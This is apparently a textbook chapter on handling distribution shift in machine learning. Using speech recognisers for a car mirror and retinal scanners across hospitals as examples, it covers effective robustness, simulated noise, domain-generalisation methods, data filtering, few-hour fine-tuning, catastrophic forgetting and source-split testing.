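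Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers on standard photographs and on photographs from new sources. They plotted each model's accuracy on the standard test, $a_{\text{std}}$, against its accuracy on the shifted one, $a_{\text{shift}}$. Most models lay close to a straight line once both axes used the logit scale, which stretches the regions near 0% and 100%:

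$$\operatorname{logit}(a_{\text{shift}}) \approx c + k \cdot \operatorname{logit}(a_{\text{std}}), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The constants $c$ and $k$ come from fitting the line to ordinary models. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the difference between its accuracy on the shifted data and the accuracy $\hat{a}$ that the line predicts:

$$\rho(f) = a_{\text{shift}}(f) - \hat{a}\big(a_{\text{std}}(f)\big)$$

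Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 65% on images from a new camera, where the line predicts 60%. Its effective robustness is 5 points. A second model scores 90% on the standard test and 70% on the new camera's images, where the line predicts 72%. Its effective robustness is −2 points, but a clinic should still choose it because it is more accurate on the new camera.

Most of the training techniques that Taori and colleagues tested made models no more accurate on new data than their accuracy on the original test set would predict. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but left much of the gap between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on new data.

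Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a similar linear relation for satellite images and wildlife photographs. The relation was much weaker for some artificial distortions and for a test in which models detect tumours in tissue from a new hospital. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that for some models on that tumour test, accuracy at the new hospital fell as accuracy at the old ones rose. A team that always picks the model with the highest accuracy at the old hospitals could pick one of the worst for the new hospital.

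Fine-tuning can raise a model's accuracy on one data source without raising it on others. Radford and colleagues cite an image model whose accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points on the collection used for fine-tuning, with no average gain on seven other collections of the same kinds of object.

For speech, Ngo and colleagues used the clean LibriSpeech test set as the standard test and five other sets as shifted data: sentences read by volunteers, interviews with speakers of African American English, dinner parties, meetings recorded through headsets, and meetings recorded through a distant microphone. The last column below shows the average of their published error rates on the five shifted sets.

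| Model | Labelled training data | LibriSpeech | Five other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | LibriSpeech | 2.7% | 47.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, with extra unlabelled audiobooks | LibriSpeech | 1.8% | 38.6% |
| OLMoASR tiny | Web audio | 5.1% | 35.1% |
| OLMoASR large, second version | Web audio | 2.7% | 22.7% |
| Whisper large-v2 | Web audio | 2.7% | 20.8% |

The large OLMoASR model and the first wav2vec model have the same error rate on LibriSpeech, but OLMoASR makes less than half as many errors on the other tests. Even the tiny OLMoASR model makes slightly fewer errors than the second wav2vec model on those tests, though it makes almost three times as many on LibriSpeech.

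The straight line is only a rough guide for these recognisers. Two of the 11 models trained on LibriSpeech have error rates of 2.0% and 2.1% on LibriSpeech itself, but average 41% and 55% on the other five tests. But all 11 average more than 38% on those tests, so the advantage of training on web audio is larger than this scatter.

This comparison doesn't isolate variety either, because LibriSpeech has 960 hours and the large OLMoASR model trained on 680,000. Ngo and colleagues also compared equal amounts of web audio and audio from a pool of academic collections, with 113,000 hours of each. Training on web audio gave lower error rates, particularly on long recordings, even though the academic pool included the training portions of some of the test collections. When training continued to 452,000 hours, with four passes through the academic pool but new audio from the web, the two models'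 error rates on short clips were within 0.2 points of each other.

The choice of standard test also affects the result. OLMoASR wasn't trained on LibriSpeech, so part of its effective robustness comes from doing worse on LibriSpeech than models that were. Likhomanenko and colleagues found that a model's error on TED talks predicted its error on social-media videos well ($r^2 = 0.9$), while its error on sentences read by volunteers hardly did ($r^2 = 0.2$). They had only a few models, so the exact values mean little. What matters to drivers is still the error on recordings from the mirror itself.

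### Simulated variation

Adding simulated noise to a clip doesn't change its correct transcript, so nobody has to transcribe it again. Simulation also lets a team create conditions it has no time to record. In 2018, Narayanan and colleagues drew a random setting for each training clip from 3 million simulated rooms. Each room had up to four noise sources, a microphone 1 to 10 metres from the speaker, and speech between 0 and 30 decibels louder than the noise.

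For the model trained on search queries and dictation, this simulation cut the error on noisy dictation from 30.6% to 12.3% and barely changed the error on clean dictation (from 7.7% to 7.8%). The result for the pooled model was less favourable.

| Test audio | Pooled | Pooled with simulated noise |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation with noise | 24.5% | 15.5% |
| Voice search with noise | 15.6% | 13.9% |
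| Dictation, 16 kHz | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| Dictation, 8 kHz | 7.9% | 10.1% |
| Telephone conversations | 20.9% | 22.3% |

The pooled model got worse on clean speech, and on noisy dictation it never matched the smaller model's 12.3% error. The team had added noise only to voice search, dictation and call-centre audio, which made up about a fifth of the pool. The researchers think the model therefore saw too few clean and noisy examples of each, and that learning to handle several domains, sampling rates and noises at once is harder. Simulated compression had a similar effect, lowering the error on heavily compressed MP3 audio from 13.5% to 11.1% but raising it on most other tests.

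These tests used noise recordings and room settings absent from the training data, but the same simulator produced the test and training audio, so gains on real noise may be smaller. When Likhomanenko and colleagues added noise and echoes to their pooled model's training data, its error on real dinner-party recordings fell from 56.9% to 51.7%. On noisy videos it fell only from 22.4% to 21.5%, and on one set of telephone calls it rose from 5.8% to 6.3%.

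In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng warns against adding the same hour of car noise to 1,000 hours of speech. The mistake is easy to make because most people can't tell one stretch of car noise from another, so the result sounds fine to them. But the model trains on the same hour of noise 1,000 times and may learn to handle that recording rather than car noise in general. With the mirror team's 49,980 hours, the hour of noise would repeat about 50,000 times.

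Ng points out that a model trained on 1,000 hours of car noise could still overfit if the noise came from only 10 cars. It would be better to record a few minutes in each of several hundred cars, at different speeds, on different roads and with the windows open and closed. The team can check for overfitting by keeping the noise from some cars out of training and comparing the model's error on those cars with its error on the cars used in training.

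Adding engine noise to old dictation recordings, even if the noise is perfect, doesn't remove every difference between them and speech in a car. People raise their voices in a noisy car, and they ask for streets rather than dictating letters. Testing the model on the 5 hours of real mirror recordings in the dev set shows how much of the problem the simulation has solved.

Varied real audio can partly replace simulated noise in training. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on audio from the web, relying on its variety instead of adding noise. They tested Whisper and 14 models whose training data included LibriSpeech on LibriSpeech clips mixed with the sound of a busy pub. Many of those models did better than Whisper when the noise was faint, but Whisper had the lowest error once the speech was less than 10 decibels louder than the noise.

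### Training methods meant to ignore the source

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, lowers the average error over all the training examples without using information about which source each one came from. Researchers have proposed many methods that use this information, hoping that a model will learn what the sources have in common. Three have been particularly influential.

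**Domain-adversarial training.** Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2016), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, train three networks together. For X-rays from several hospitals, the method works like this:

1. A feature network $F$ turns each image into a representation.
2. A label classifier $C$ predicts the diagnosis from the representation, and a domain classifier $D$ predicts the hospital.
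3. Training adjusts $D$ to predict the hospital better, but adjusts $F$ in the direction that makes $D$'s predictions worse.

With $L_{\text{label}}$ and $L_{\text{domain}}$ for the errors of the two classifiers and $\mu$ for the weight on hiding the hospital, the objective is

$$\min_{F,\,C}\ \max_{D}\ \big[\,L_{\text{label}}(F, C) - \mu\, L_{\text{domain}}(F, D)\,\big]$$

If $D$ can do no better than guess, the representations from the two hospitals look alike, and the distance in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is small. The method needs images from the new hospital but no labels. However, it does nothing to keep $\lambda$, the other term in the bound, small.

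The two chest X-ray collections from NIH and Mount Sinai show how this can go wrong. Their pneumonia rates were 1.2% and 34.2%. If the representations have exactly the same distribution at both hospitals, the classifier must flag the same share $q$ of images at each. Its error rate at a hospital is at least the gap between $q$ and the disease rate there, so the two error rates add up to at least

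$$|q - 1.2\%| + |q - 34.2\%| \;\ge\; 33.0\%$$

A model that never flags anyone has error rates of 1.2% and 34.2% at the two hospitals, a total of 35.4%. Perfect matching would therefore leave almost no room to improve on this useless model. A team can reduce the problem by first balancing disease rates between the hospitals.

**Group-robust training.** Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the error of the worst group instead of the average:

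$$\min_{h}\ \max_{g}\ \epsilon_g(h)$$

Here $\epsilon_g(h)$ is the error of model $h$ on group $g$. During training, the method keeps increasing the weight of whichever group currently has the highest error. This suits a speech recogniser that works in quiet rooms but fails for the 1% of users who are driving. The researchers found that the method also needs strong regularisation, because a large network can otherwise fit every group's training examples almost perfectly, so that no group has a high training error left to reduce. The method offers no guarantee for a scanner that is in none of the groups, and it can give extra weight to a group with many wrong labels even when further training on that group won't improve the model.

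*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes learning a representation for which the same classifier is best at every source. Suppose 60% of portable X-rays show pneumonia at one hospital and 20% at another. The best classifier for the first hospital would give more weight to an X-ray being portable than the best classifier for the second, so the method penalises a representation that reveals whether the X-ray is portable. The representation can keep information about fluid in the lungs if fluid is equally strong evidence of pneumonia at both hospitals. The practical version adds a penalty for each source, which is larger the more a slight change to the classifier could reduce that source's error.

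*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that the method can fail even in a simple linear setting unless there are more training sources than misleading features. A team with scans from three hospitals that differ in dozens of ways has far too few sources to meet that condition.

These methods have done poorly in careful comparisons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of seven image collections, each with several domains. Models were trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out, and every method got the same network and the same amount of tuning. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Earlier papers had often compared a well-tuned new method with a poorly tuned standard one. Some had also chosen their settings using the test domain,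 which a team with no labels from the new source can't do.

WILDS, a benchmark by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), uses shifts from real applications. In one test, models learn to detect tumours in tissue from three hospitals and are then tested on tissue from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. Ordinary training gave 93% accuracy on the familiar hospitals and 70% on the new one. On the new hospital, group-robust training gave 68% and invariant risk minimisation 64%. The results varied so much with the random seed that we can't rank the three methods, but neither special method solved the problem. Group-robust training did help in a test on detecting abusive comments, where, unlike in the tumour test, every group appeared in the training data. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 56% to 70%.

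Later gains have come mostly from other changes. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), varying the colours of the tissue images during ordinary training, to simulate differences in staining between laboratories, raised accuracy at the new hospital from about 71% to 82%. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averaged a network's adjustable values over many training steps and improved on the best earlier results by 1.6 points across five image collections. Neither technique needs to know which hospital or domain an example came from.

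Ordinary training on varied data, with suitable simulated variation added, is therefore the sensible starting point for most teams. Group-robust training is worth trying when the training data already includes the group on which the model performs poorly.

### When to leave data out

The clearest reason for excluding data is that its labels are wrong. Ngo and colleagues started with about 2 million hours of English web audio, removed transcripts that looked unreliable, and trained the same tiny model on what remained.

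| Transcripts removed | Hours left | Average WER on 14 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,010,447 | 37.2% |
| Those with repeated lines | 1,207,676 | 22.7% |
| Those with repeated lines or mostly in capitals | 1,139,722 | 21.9% |
| The same, and those mostly in lower case | 944,106 | 22.6% |
| Those very different from a machine transcript of the same audio | 908,923 | 20.7% |

Discarding 40% of the hours of audio cut the error by 14.5 points, while using 20 times as much filtered data cut it by only 2.1 points. Repeated lines are common in automatic captions and misalign the text with the audio. Removing lower-case transcripts as well made the result slightly worse, so that filter probably discarded some good data.

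Filters like these depend on someone looking at the data. Radford and colleagues found that most of their 9,000 hours of supposed Welsh-to-English translation data was English speech with English captions, because a program had mislabeled the speech as Welsh.

Sources can also follow different labelling rules, each of them correct. Many of Whisper's web transcripts included the speaker's name, and early versions of the model invented names that nobody could have known from the audio. The team fixed this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without names. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng points out that a house of a given size costs far more in New York than in Detroit, so someone predicting New York prices from size alone should leave out the Detroit data. If the model also receives the city as an input, the two sets no longer conflict. Similarly, a speech recogniser could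 receive a tag showing whether the customer wants every "um" in the transcript.

When disease rates differ greatly between hospitals, a model can also use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting disease. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on pairs of chest X-ray collections. In 43% of the settings they tried, adding a second hospital lowered accuracy for the worst-served group of patients across the two hospitals. Instead of leaving out the second hospital entirely, a team can often drop some cases so that each disease is equally common at both, as in Zech and colleagues' experiment with equal pneumonia rates, though this makes the training set smaller.

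Irrelevant data can use up capacity in a small model. Radford and colleagues compared models trained only on English transcription with models that also learned other languages and translation. With the same amount of computing spent on English, the small models did worse on English after the mixed training, while the largest did slightly better. Ng says a team building a cat detector should leave out scanned historical documents because they have so little in common with photographs of cats.

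The old data also become less useful as the new data grow. In Ben-David and colleagues' analysis, the best weight for the old source falls to zero once there are enough new data, and this happens sooner if the two sources are far apart. The team has far too little data to reach that point with 5 hours from the mirror, but with 5,000 hours it would have to check whether the old data still help.

The direct way to check a doubtful source is to train the model with and without it and compare the two versions on the dev set from the new device. Teams often run such comparisons on a small model to save money, but Whisper's results with other languages show that a source's effect can reverse in a large model. If the source makes a clear difference in the small model, the test is worth repeating at a second size before deciding whether to keep the source.

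## Adapting a model to a new source with little data

Even with a well-chosen training set, a model usually makes some errors on a new source. A team with a few hours of labelled recordings from that source can fine-tune the trained model on them. In 2018, Narayanan and colleagues measured how much a few hours of recordings help.

### Ten hours of telephone speech

The researchers fine-tuned copies of two recognisers, the pooled model and the one trained on voice search and dictation, on 10 to 700 hours of telephone conversations. For comparison, the model they trained from scratch on all 700 hours had a WER of 13.5%.

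| Telephone speech used | Starting from the pooled model | Starting from voice search and dictation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 31.4% |
| 10 hours | 13.2% | 16.3% |
| 30 hours | 12.2% | 14.6% |
| 100 hours | 11.3% | 13.0% |
| 700 hours | 10.1% | 10.9% |

The pooled model's 162,000 hours of training did not fully transfer to telephone speech, but after fine-tuning on 10 hours of it, the model did slightly better than one trained from scratch on 700 hours. The narrower model needed about 100 hours to do as well, so the wider pool saved the team roughly 90 hours of transcription. The old data still helped when the team had all 700 hours.

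This suggests that the 50,000 hours would help the rear-view mirror team mainly by making its 10 new hours much more useful for training. The team may gain less than Google did, because it needs some of those 10 hours for testing. Google's pool also included call-centre audio, which resembles telephone conversations. If the team's old recordings contain nothing similar to speech in a car, the 16.3% is probably a better guide than the 13.2%.

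Likhomanenko and colleagues found the same pattern with their model trained on five public collections. Ten minutes of transcribed videos reduced its error on noisy videos from 22.4% to 21.6%, one hour reduced it to 19.2%, and 10 hours to 17.8%. Another 90 hours reduced it by only 0.4 points. One hour was almost enough to match their model trained on 5,000 hours of videos.

Part of the gain from adaptation can come from learning how the customer wants transcripts written. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling ASR Improves Zero and Few Shot Learning*, adapted a very large recogniser to companies' earnings calls. Training it on ten hours of calls cut its error rate from 6.5% to 2.4%, about the same as training a model from scratch on 5,000 hours. But a quarter of the original errors were "uh" and "um", which the model wrote down and the reference transcripts left out. Under a scoring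 rule that ignores such differences, the error rate fell from 4.4% to 2.3%, so roughly half of the improvement came from matching the transcripts' style. A short program that deletes every "um" might have produced much of that half without any training.

### How to fine-tune on a few hours

In the telephone experiment, the researchers updated every layer of the network, used a lower learning rate than in the original training and stopped early. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's adjustable values. A low rate keeps the new model close to the old one, and stopping early prevents it from memorising the 10 hours. The mirror team could proceed like this:

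1. Measure the old model's error on the mirror dev set and on test sets from the old domains.
2. Check that every training clip matches its transcript. Whisper takes in at most 30 seconds at a time, and *SURE-Tagger* (2026) reports that cutting longer clips to 30 seconds but keeping their full transcripts raised the error from 37% to between 50% and 58%.
3. Try several learning rates. For a large version of Whisper, *WorldSpeech* (2026) uses 0.00001, builds up to it over the first tenth of the training steps (500 at most) and goes through the data once.
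4. Measure the dev error often and keep the version with the lowest. *PAREDA* (2026) describes a team that checked every 500 steps while training on a large collection of accents, then more often on its own small set.
5. Mix in some of the old recordings and compare the result with a version trained without them.
6. Repeat the measurements from the first step.

Fine-tuning with poor settings can make a model worse. In *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026), Whisper's error was 29.7% before adaptation. A first attempt at fine-tuning on 10 hours or less per language raised the error, but better settings lowered it to 26.0%. The choice of recordings matters too. *SURE-Tagger* compares ways of picking a single hour of speech to train on. Only one beat the unadapted model in all three runs, reducing the error from 36.8%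 to 31.7% on average.

Several other studies from 2026 measured the effect of fine-tuning on current models. In *Synthetic Audio Generation Framework for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition* (2026), Bagat, Zhang and colleagues used radio calls between pilots and controllers. In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026), Huber, Kernahan and Waibel adapted Whisper to one German speaker whose illness affects the muscles used in speech. *SpeakPay* (2026) covers spoken payment commands in Nepali, and *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) mostly uses television programmes. Godambe and colleagues fine-tuned one of Nvidia's open models on their Indian customer-service calls.

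| Study | New labelled speech | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SpeakPay* | 403 commands | 130.0% | 43.1% |
| Bagat and colleagues | 1.2 hours | 63.3% | 22.7% |
| Huber and colleagues | 1.4 hours | 128.4% | 15.8% |
| Huber and colleagues | 22.5 hours | 128.4% | 10.7% |
| Godambe and colleagues, English | 50 hours | 29.5% | 15.2% |
| *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* | 785 hours | 28.6% | 25.6% |

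The gains are largest where the original model was almost useless, and they also depend on how closely the new recordings resemble real use. For the results in the table, Huber and colleagues' speaker read fairy tales aloud in both the training and test recordings. On the same person's everyday speech, the model trained on 1.4 hours of recordings still had an error of 38.0%, and training on 22.5 hours reduced it to 16.1%. The mirror team should therefore record drivers making real requests instead of reading from a script.

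The Nepali model completed only a third of the payments correctly, even after its word error rate (WER) fell by two-thirds. A version trained on 300 commands had a higher WER (54.1%) but completed 38% of the payments correctly. The test seems to have had 60 commands, so that difference is about three payments.

Godambe and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on their 50 hours. Its error was 24.1%, compared with 15.2% for the fine-tuned model. In Hindi, fine-tuning reduced the error of Nvidia's model from 44.4% to 23.3%. The researchers suggest that the Hindi model ended up worse than the English one because it had started with 2,900 hours of labelled speech, compared with 24,500 for English.

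Adding synthetic speech to a small set of real recordings can slightly improve a model. Bagat and colleagues used a computer to change the voices in real radio calls, then simulated the radio channel. A model trained only on this synthetic speech had an error of 24.2%. The best mixture of real and synthetic speech gave 21.6%, about one percentage point lower than real speech alone. However, they needed real calls and their transcripts to make the synthetic speech, so it did not replace collecting data.

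### Why the old domains get worse

Fine-tuning on telephone speech raised the Google models' error on other kinds of speech. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because every domain shares the same adjustable values, while fine-tuning lowers the error only on the new recordings. Let $L_{\text{new}}$ and $L_{\text{old}}$ be the training errors on the two kinds of speech and $\alpha$ the learning rate. One small training step changes the error on the old domain by about

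$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\alpha\, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

Each gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast the error rises as each adjustable value increases. Adapting the model to the new domain also reduces error on the old one when both errors fall in the same direction, but increases it when they conflict. The procedure does nothing to prevent that increase.

In an extreme example, Majumdar, Acharya and colleagues took a recogniser trained on audiobooks and adapted it to one-second recordings of single words (*Damage Control During Domain Adaptation for Transducer Based Automatic Speech Recognition*, 2022).

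| What the team updated | Accuracy on single words | WER on audiobooks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.1% | 5.1% |
| All values | 96.1% | 51.1% |
| Adapters in the encoder | 93.6% | 18.2% |
| Adapters in the encoder, gentler training | 80.9% | 6.2% |
| Adapters in the prediction network | 62.6% | 6.8% |

Adapters are small networks inserted between the layers of an existing model, and training changes only the adapters. When Majumdar and colleagues wanted to preserve performance on the old domain, they kept the adapters to between 0.25% and 0.5% of the model's size. Adapters in the prediction network, which works on text, hardly helped, probably because the new data had unfamiliar sound but no unfamiliar words.

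To detect forgetting, a team has to test on the old domains before and after adaptation. Majumdar and colleagues chose between versions by setting a limit $\kappa$ on the rise in the old error, in their case 3 percentage points. With one old test set, their score is

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\kappa - \text{rise in old WER}}{\kappa}\right) \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{fall in new WER}}{\text{new WER before}}\right)$$

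Suppose one version lowers the mirror error from 10% to 7% and raises the dictation error by 1 point. It scores $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.3 = 0.2$. Another lowers the mirror error to 6% but raises the dictation error by 4 points, so it scores zero.

A company can avoid harming its other products by using the adapted model only in the mirror, but forgetting can still make recognition worse for drivers. If the training recordings come from 20 people and none of them is Scottish, the model may get worse at Scottish accents. A test set of accents from the old data would reveal this, but a dev set of similar drivers won't. The team should also test for invented text, which appeared in early runs of the Swiss German project.

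The most direct remedy is to mix old recordings into the training data. Narayanan and colleagues say this preserved performance on the other domains but give no figures. A team that no longer has the old data, or has no right to use it, can instead limit how much the model changes.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to do this. It leaves each large table of values $W$ as it is and adds the product of two narrow ones:

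$$W' = W + BA$$

For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 values, $B$ might have 8 columns and $A$ might have 8 rows, so training adjusts 16,000 values instead of a million. Adjusting fewer values limits both what the model can forget and what it can learn. In Huber and colleagues' experiments, errors were 15% to 39% higher, in relative terms, with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

LoRA does not reliably prevent forgetting. Xiao, Mahmudi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition*, adapted a small version of Whisper to Lelepa, a language of Vanuatu. Full fine-tuning raised the model's error on English from 15.7% to 26.2%. LoRA raised it to about 19% or 21% (the paper gives both figures), but applying LoRA only to the encoder raised it to 31.3%. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Factorization for Robust Model Adaptation* (2025), LoRA raised Whisper's error on old data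 from 11% to 63% in one case. Adding a penalty for large changes reduced the forgetting and gave comparable results on the new data.

**Averaging the old and new models.** Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2022), in *Weight Averaging*, fine-tune the old values $\theta_{\text{old}}$ to get $\theta_{\text{new}}$ and then combine the two:

$$\theta = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

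Suppose that, on the straight line between the old model and the new one, error on the old source is a parabola that is lowest at the old model, and error on the new source is a parabola that is lowest at the new model. Halfway between them, error on the old source has risen by only a quarter of its full increase, and error on the new source has fallen by three-quarters of its full decrease. Real error curves are less regular, but this is roughly why a model between the two can keep most of the old model's accuracy on the old source and most of the new model's improvement on the new one.

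The researchers trained a recogniser on six varieties of English in turn. With plain fine-tuning, its average error at the end was 15.3%. Averaging after each step reduced this to 13.7%, and retraining on 2,000 stored clips from earlier varieties reduced it to 14.2%. When they trained on five languages in turn, the error on American English rose from 17.3% to 59.4% with plain fine-tuning, but only to 21.2% with averaging. However, the error on Russian, the last language, was higher with averaging, at 15.5% instead of 11.0%. *Model Merging* (2026) describes averaging as a common way to recover lost skills, though researchers have studied this use less systematically than others.

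Adapters are another option if the device is always known. In *Using Adapters to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022), Vander Eeckt and Van hamme give each task its own adapters. A company could load one set for the mirror and another for phones while sharing the rest of the model. Similarly, retraining only the segmentation network for a new eye scanner leaves the referral network unchanged.

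### When nobody has labelled the new data

A recogniser can train on its own transcripts of recordings from the new source, which researchers call pseudo-labels. Godambe and colleagues used two models, both already fine-tuned on their 50 labelled hours, to transcribe 5,000 hours of customers' speech. They kept the 747 hours on which the two transcripts differed by less than 20%. Further training on these cut the error of Nvidia's model from 15.2% to 13.2%.

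This works only if most of the transcripts the team keeps are right. A model that leaves words out will learn from its own transcripts to keep leaving them out. Two models can also agree on a wrong transcript, particularly if they were trained on the same labelled speech. They will agree most often on easy recordings, so recordings from the noisiest cars might never reach the training set.

Xiao and colleagues filtered 4 million hours of machine-transcribed videos in several ways for their earnings-call recogniser. They removed transcripts with fewer than one word every two seconds, which would catch many of the gaps in the 2019 recogniser's output. They also dropped the least confident fifth, the fifth on which two models disagreed most, and the fifth on which they agreed most, since a model learns little from easy clips. They favoured videos with rare words. Filtering by disagreement and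 rarity removed 1.9 million hours, left the overall error about the same, and cut the error on rare words from 11.0% to 10.6%.

Some methods adjust the model while it is in use. Many networks rescale their internal signals by subtracting an average and dividing by the standard deviation, $z = (x-\mu)/\sigma$, with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ taken from the training data. Recomputing both on unlabelled scans from the new machine can cancel a uniform change in brightness. This assumes that the new patients resemble those in the training data. If most patients in one clinic have fluid in the retina, the new average includes the effect of the fluid, and subtracting it removes some of the evidence of disease.

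Another version adjusts the model's parameters to make its answers more confident. This helps only if the model's most likely answer is usually right. A speech recogniser that wrongly rates silence as most likely would become more confident in that error. Continual updating also means the model in use is no longer exactly the one the team tested.

### Making one scanner's images look like another's

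With images, a team can convert labelled scans from the old machine into the style of the new one. UW Ophthalmology's *Training Deep Learning Models to Work on Multiple Devices by Cross-Domain Learning* describes GANSeg, a system that outlines the layers of the retina. Its developers had labelled scans from a Heidelberg machine and only unlabelled ones from a Topcon. It works like this:

1. One network learns to give Heidelberg scans the look of Topcon scans, and another learns the reverse. Both belong to a generative adversarial network, in which a further network tries to tell converted images from real ones and training pushes the converters to fool it.
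2. Each converted scan keeps the labels of the original, because a change of style should not move the layers.
3. A segmentation network trains on the original scans, the Topcon-style versions and versions converted back to the Heidelberg style.

On new Heidelberg scans, GANSeg matched human graders. On Topcon scans, it did better than a network trained only on Heidelberg images.

The method assumes that conversion changes only the style of a scan. But the converter is trained to match the Topcon collection as a whole. If the Topcon patients are sicker, it can improve the match by adding fluid to healthy retinas, which makes the labels on those scans wrong. The danger is greater if a hospital converts each patient's scan before diagnosis, because an added or erased lesion then directly affects the result. GANSeg uses converted scans for training but analyzes the patient's real scan.

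Scanning the same eyes on both machines reduces this risk because the converter can learn from matched pairs. *Optical Coherence Tomography Image Enhancement and Layer Detection Using Cycle-GAN* used 244 eyes scanned on both Zeiss and Heidelberg machines. The team trained its networks to go straight from the Zeiss scan to the outline of a retinal layer on the Heidelberg scan, because errors could add up over several conversions. The number of converters also grows quickly with the number of devices. *Addressing inter-device variations in optical coherence tomography angiography* points out that direct conversion among five devices takes 20 converters, one for each direction between each pair.

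Some models need no conversion. *Validation of Deep Learning–Based Automatic Retinal Layer Segmentation Algorithms* reports that networks trained on 25,728 image slices worked well without adaptation on machines from a second manufacturer. The ophthalmologists working with De Fauw and colleagues first outlined about a tenth as many slices, though the tasks and machines differ. A team should therefore measure the error on the new machine before building a converter.

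### Street names and other vocabulary

When a recogniser writes a common word in place of a street name, the team can often correct this with text alone. During the beam search, the program can score each possible transcript as

$$\log P(\text{words} \mid \text{sound}) + a \log P_{\text{LM}}(\text{words}) + b \times (\text{number of words on the list})$$

The middle term comes from a separate language model, which the team can train on navigation requests. The last term adds a bonus for words on a list, such as the names of nearby streets. Suppose the recogniser gives "turn into barley road" a probability of 0.05 and "turn into Barlow Road" 0.02. With $b = 1.5$, the bonus multiplies the second figure by about 4.5, to 0.09, so the recogniser chooses "Barlow Road".

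If the bonus is too large or the list too long, the recognizer starts transcribing ordinary words as street names. The team therefore has to set $a$ and $b$ on the dev set, and could limit the list to streets near the car. Neither term can restore a name that the search has already dropped.

Adding a language model trained on video transcripts reduced the error of Likhomanenko and colleagues' model on noisy videos from 22.4% to 19.3%, and adding one trained on general web text reduced it to 19.5%. Combining the video language model with fine-tuning on 10 hours of audio reduced the error to 15.3%, so the gains from the two methods mostly added up. However, a model can't learn how a new accent or microphone sounds from text, so text can't replace recordings from the car.

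Recognisers built around large language models can learn from text more directly. *Closing the Speech-Text Gap with Limited Audio for Effective Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that adapting one to banking calls with text alone improved its results on those calls and did little harm elsewhere. Training on a fifth of the banking audio with its transcripts also improved the banking results but noticeably raised the error on the old data.

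Teaching a model a few names by ordinary fine-tuning can cause severe forgetting. In *Rare Word Recognition and Translation Without Fine-Tuning via Task Vector* (2025), fine-tuning Whisper to translate rare words made its Chinese transcription collapse, while merging the changes into the original model limited the damage. With more data, the gains on names can be large. *Domain-Adaptive ASR for Telephony AI Agents* (Bunyang, 2026) reports that the share of wrong characters in Thai names and addresses fell from 17.0% to 3.8% after fine-tuning, though the company that built the system ran the test.

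### Choosing a method

The amounts in this table are rough, and in every case the team also needs labelled examples from the new source for testing.

| Available for adaptation | Method to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Only text or a list of names | A new language model or a bonus for listed words | Ordinary words that turn into names |
| Many unlabelled recordings and a model that is mostly right | Training on filtered pseudo-labels | Omitted words and the noisiest recordings |
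| Unlabelled scans from the new machine and labelled ones from the old | Converting the old scans for training | Disease added or erased by the conversion |
| Unlabelled cases that arrive only during use | Recomputing the averages inside the network | Results when the mix of patients changes |
| Up to about an hour of labelled speech | Fine-tuning with several settings and seeds | Whether every run beats the old model |
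| One to 100 hours of labelled speech | Fine-tuning all values, with old data mixed in | The error on old domains and rare accents |
| Hundreds of labelled hours | Fine-tuning, or retraining on old and new data together | Whether the old data still help |
| About 150 partly outlined scans from a new machine | Retraining the segmentation network alone | The tissue maps as well as the referrals |

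## Testing on new sources before deployment

The mirror team can record its test set on the device it plans to sell. A company that makes a diagnostic for hospitals can't collect scans from every future customer, so it has to estimate the error at hospitals it has no data from. It can do this using scans from the hospitals it already works with, if it divides them in the right way.

### Splitting by source

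Suppose the company has 30,000 labelled scans from three hospitals and holds back a random tenth for testing. All three hospitals then appear in both the training and test sets, so the test measures the error on new patients at familiar hospitals, and a model that has learned to recognise the hospital may do well on it. To learn how the model might perform at a fourth hospital, the company can cross-validate with whole hospitals as the groups. It sets aside every scan from hospital A, along with any scans of A's patients from B and C. It then trains the model and chooses all the settings using only the remaining scans, and measures the error at A. It repeats this for B and C.

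Teams often break the rule about settings without noticing. If they try 20 settings and keep the one that works best at hospital A, they have used A's data to build the model, so A no longer counts as a new source.

The right data to hold out depends on what will change when the system is in use. The mirror test already uses different drivers for training and testing, but a recogniser that will go into new car models needs a test that holds out entire car models, along with everyone who drove them. If all three hospitals use Topcon machines, holding out one hospital doesn't show how well the system works on scans from the Spectralis.

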